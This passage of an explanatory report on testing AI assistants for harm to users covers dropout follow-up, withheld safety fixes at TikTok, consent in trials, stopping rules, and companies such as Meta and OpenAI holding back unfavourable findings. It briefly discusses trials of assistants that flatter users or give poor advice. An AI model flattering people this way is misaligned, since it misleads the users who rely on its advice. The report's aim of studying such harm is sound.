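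Follow-up after the trial should include people who dropped out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily use of the chatbot Replika with word games. Four weeks after the final interview, it invited only participants who had completed the full study to another survey. If an assistant upset some people so much that they left, a survey like this would miss them. The 33 guidelines recommend treating a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm.

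### Consent when one group may be harmed

A long holdout can harm the people left out if the new version is safer. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document, first reported by Bloomberg, about a safety change that TikTok kept from 10 percent of its American users to measure engagement. The holdout group included about 15 million people, among them a teenager who died. This does not establish that the change would have prevented the death, but it shows why random assignment does not by itself make a holdout ethical.

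Random assignment is easiest to justify when nobody knows which group will be better off. If a company has good reason to think a change protects people, it needs a strong reason to withhold it, and should withhold it from as few people as possible. A group of 235,000 would be enough to detect a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 harm, and TikTok's group was more than 60 times that size.

Participants should normally know that they are in a trial and what might happen to them. The 33 guidelines call for informed consent and ethics review, and suggest offering the assistant to the control group afterward. In a trial of possible learning loss, however, the students who used the assistant may be the ones who need help afterward, such as extra lessons. The plan for the middle-school trial requires a parent's consent and the student's agreement. Staff would monitor the assistant's answers and be able to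 turn off harmful behavior.

Full disclosure can bias some trials, because participants who know that their chatbot may flatter them will look for flattery. The Replika study handled a similar problem by waiting until the end to ask participants for their conversations, so that they would use the chatbot more naturally. In sycophancy trials, researchers can tell participants at the start that versions of the assistant differ and that some may give poor advice, then explain the exact difference afterward. An ethics board should approve this plan in advance, and withholding the exact difference is harder to justify when participants are in crisis.

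Researchers also need to write stopping rules before a trial begins, specifying how much harm would end it. Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If researchers test the data five times at the usual 5 percent significance level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14 percent. Using a level of about 1.6 percent for each test brings the total back to 5 percent. Accepting more false alarms may still be right when the possible harm is severe, because stopping unnecessarily means learning less, whereas continuing could injure someone. After stopping a trial, researchers should keep testing participants to find out whether the harm lasts.

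### Results that companies do not publish

Outsiders learn little from even a good trial if the company keeps the result private. According to court filings described by Carrier Management (2025), Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study in which people stopped using Facebook. The filings say that those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings. HackerNoon reports that Meta said it stopped the study because its methods were flawed.

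The method may well have been flawed, since people who know they have quit Facebook may expect to feel better. But that is a reason to publish the result along with its limitations or run a better study. The account comes from a lawsuit against Meta, so it may leave out evidence in the company's favor.

People have made similar complaints about OpenAI's economic research. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report in which four unnamed people said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's negative effects. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. According to Gizmodo, Tom Cunningham, who left for METR, wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm. A company has a similar reason to hold back an unfavorable trial of harm to users, though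 these reports are not about such trials.

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which the researchers did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. Some secrecy is reasonable when a study tests whether AI helps people make weapons, but there is much less reason for it in a trial of whether students learn less algebra.

Outside researchers can ask for a contract that guarantees their right to publish, although those who depend on a company for access or money may have little power to insist on one. Publicly registering the trial's main outcome and planned end date before it begins cannot force a company to release the result, but it lets other people notice if the result is missing.
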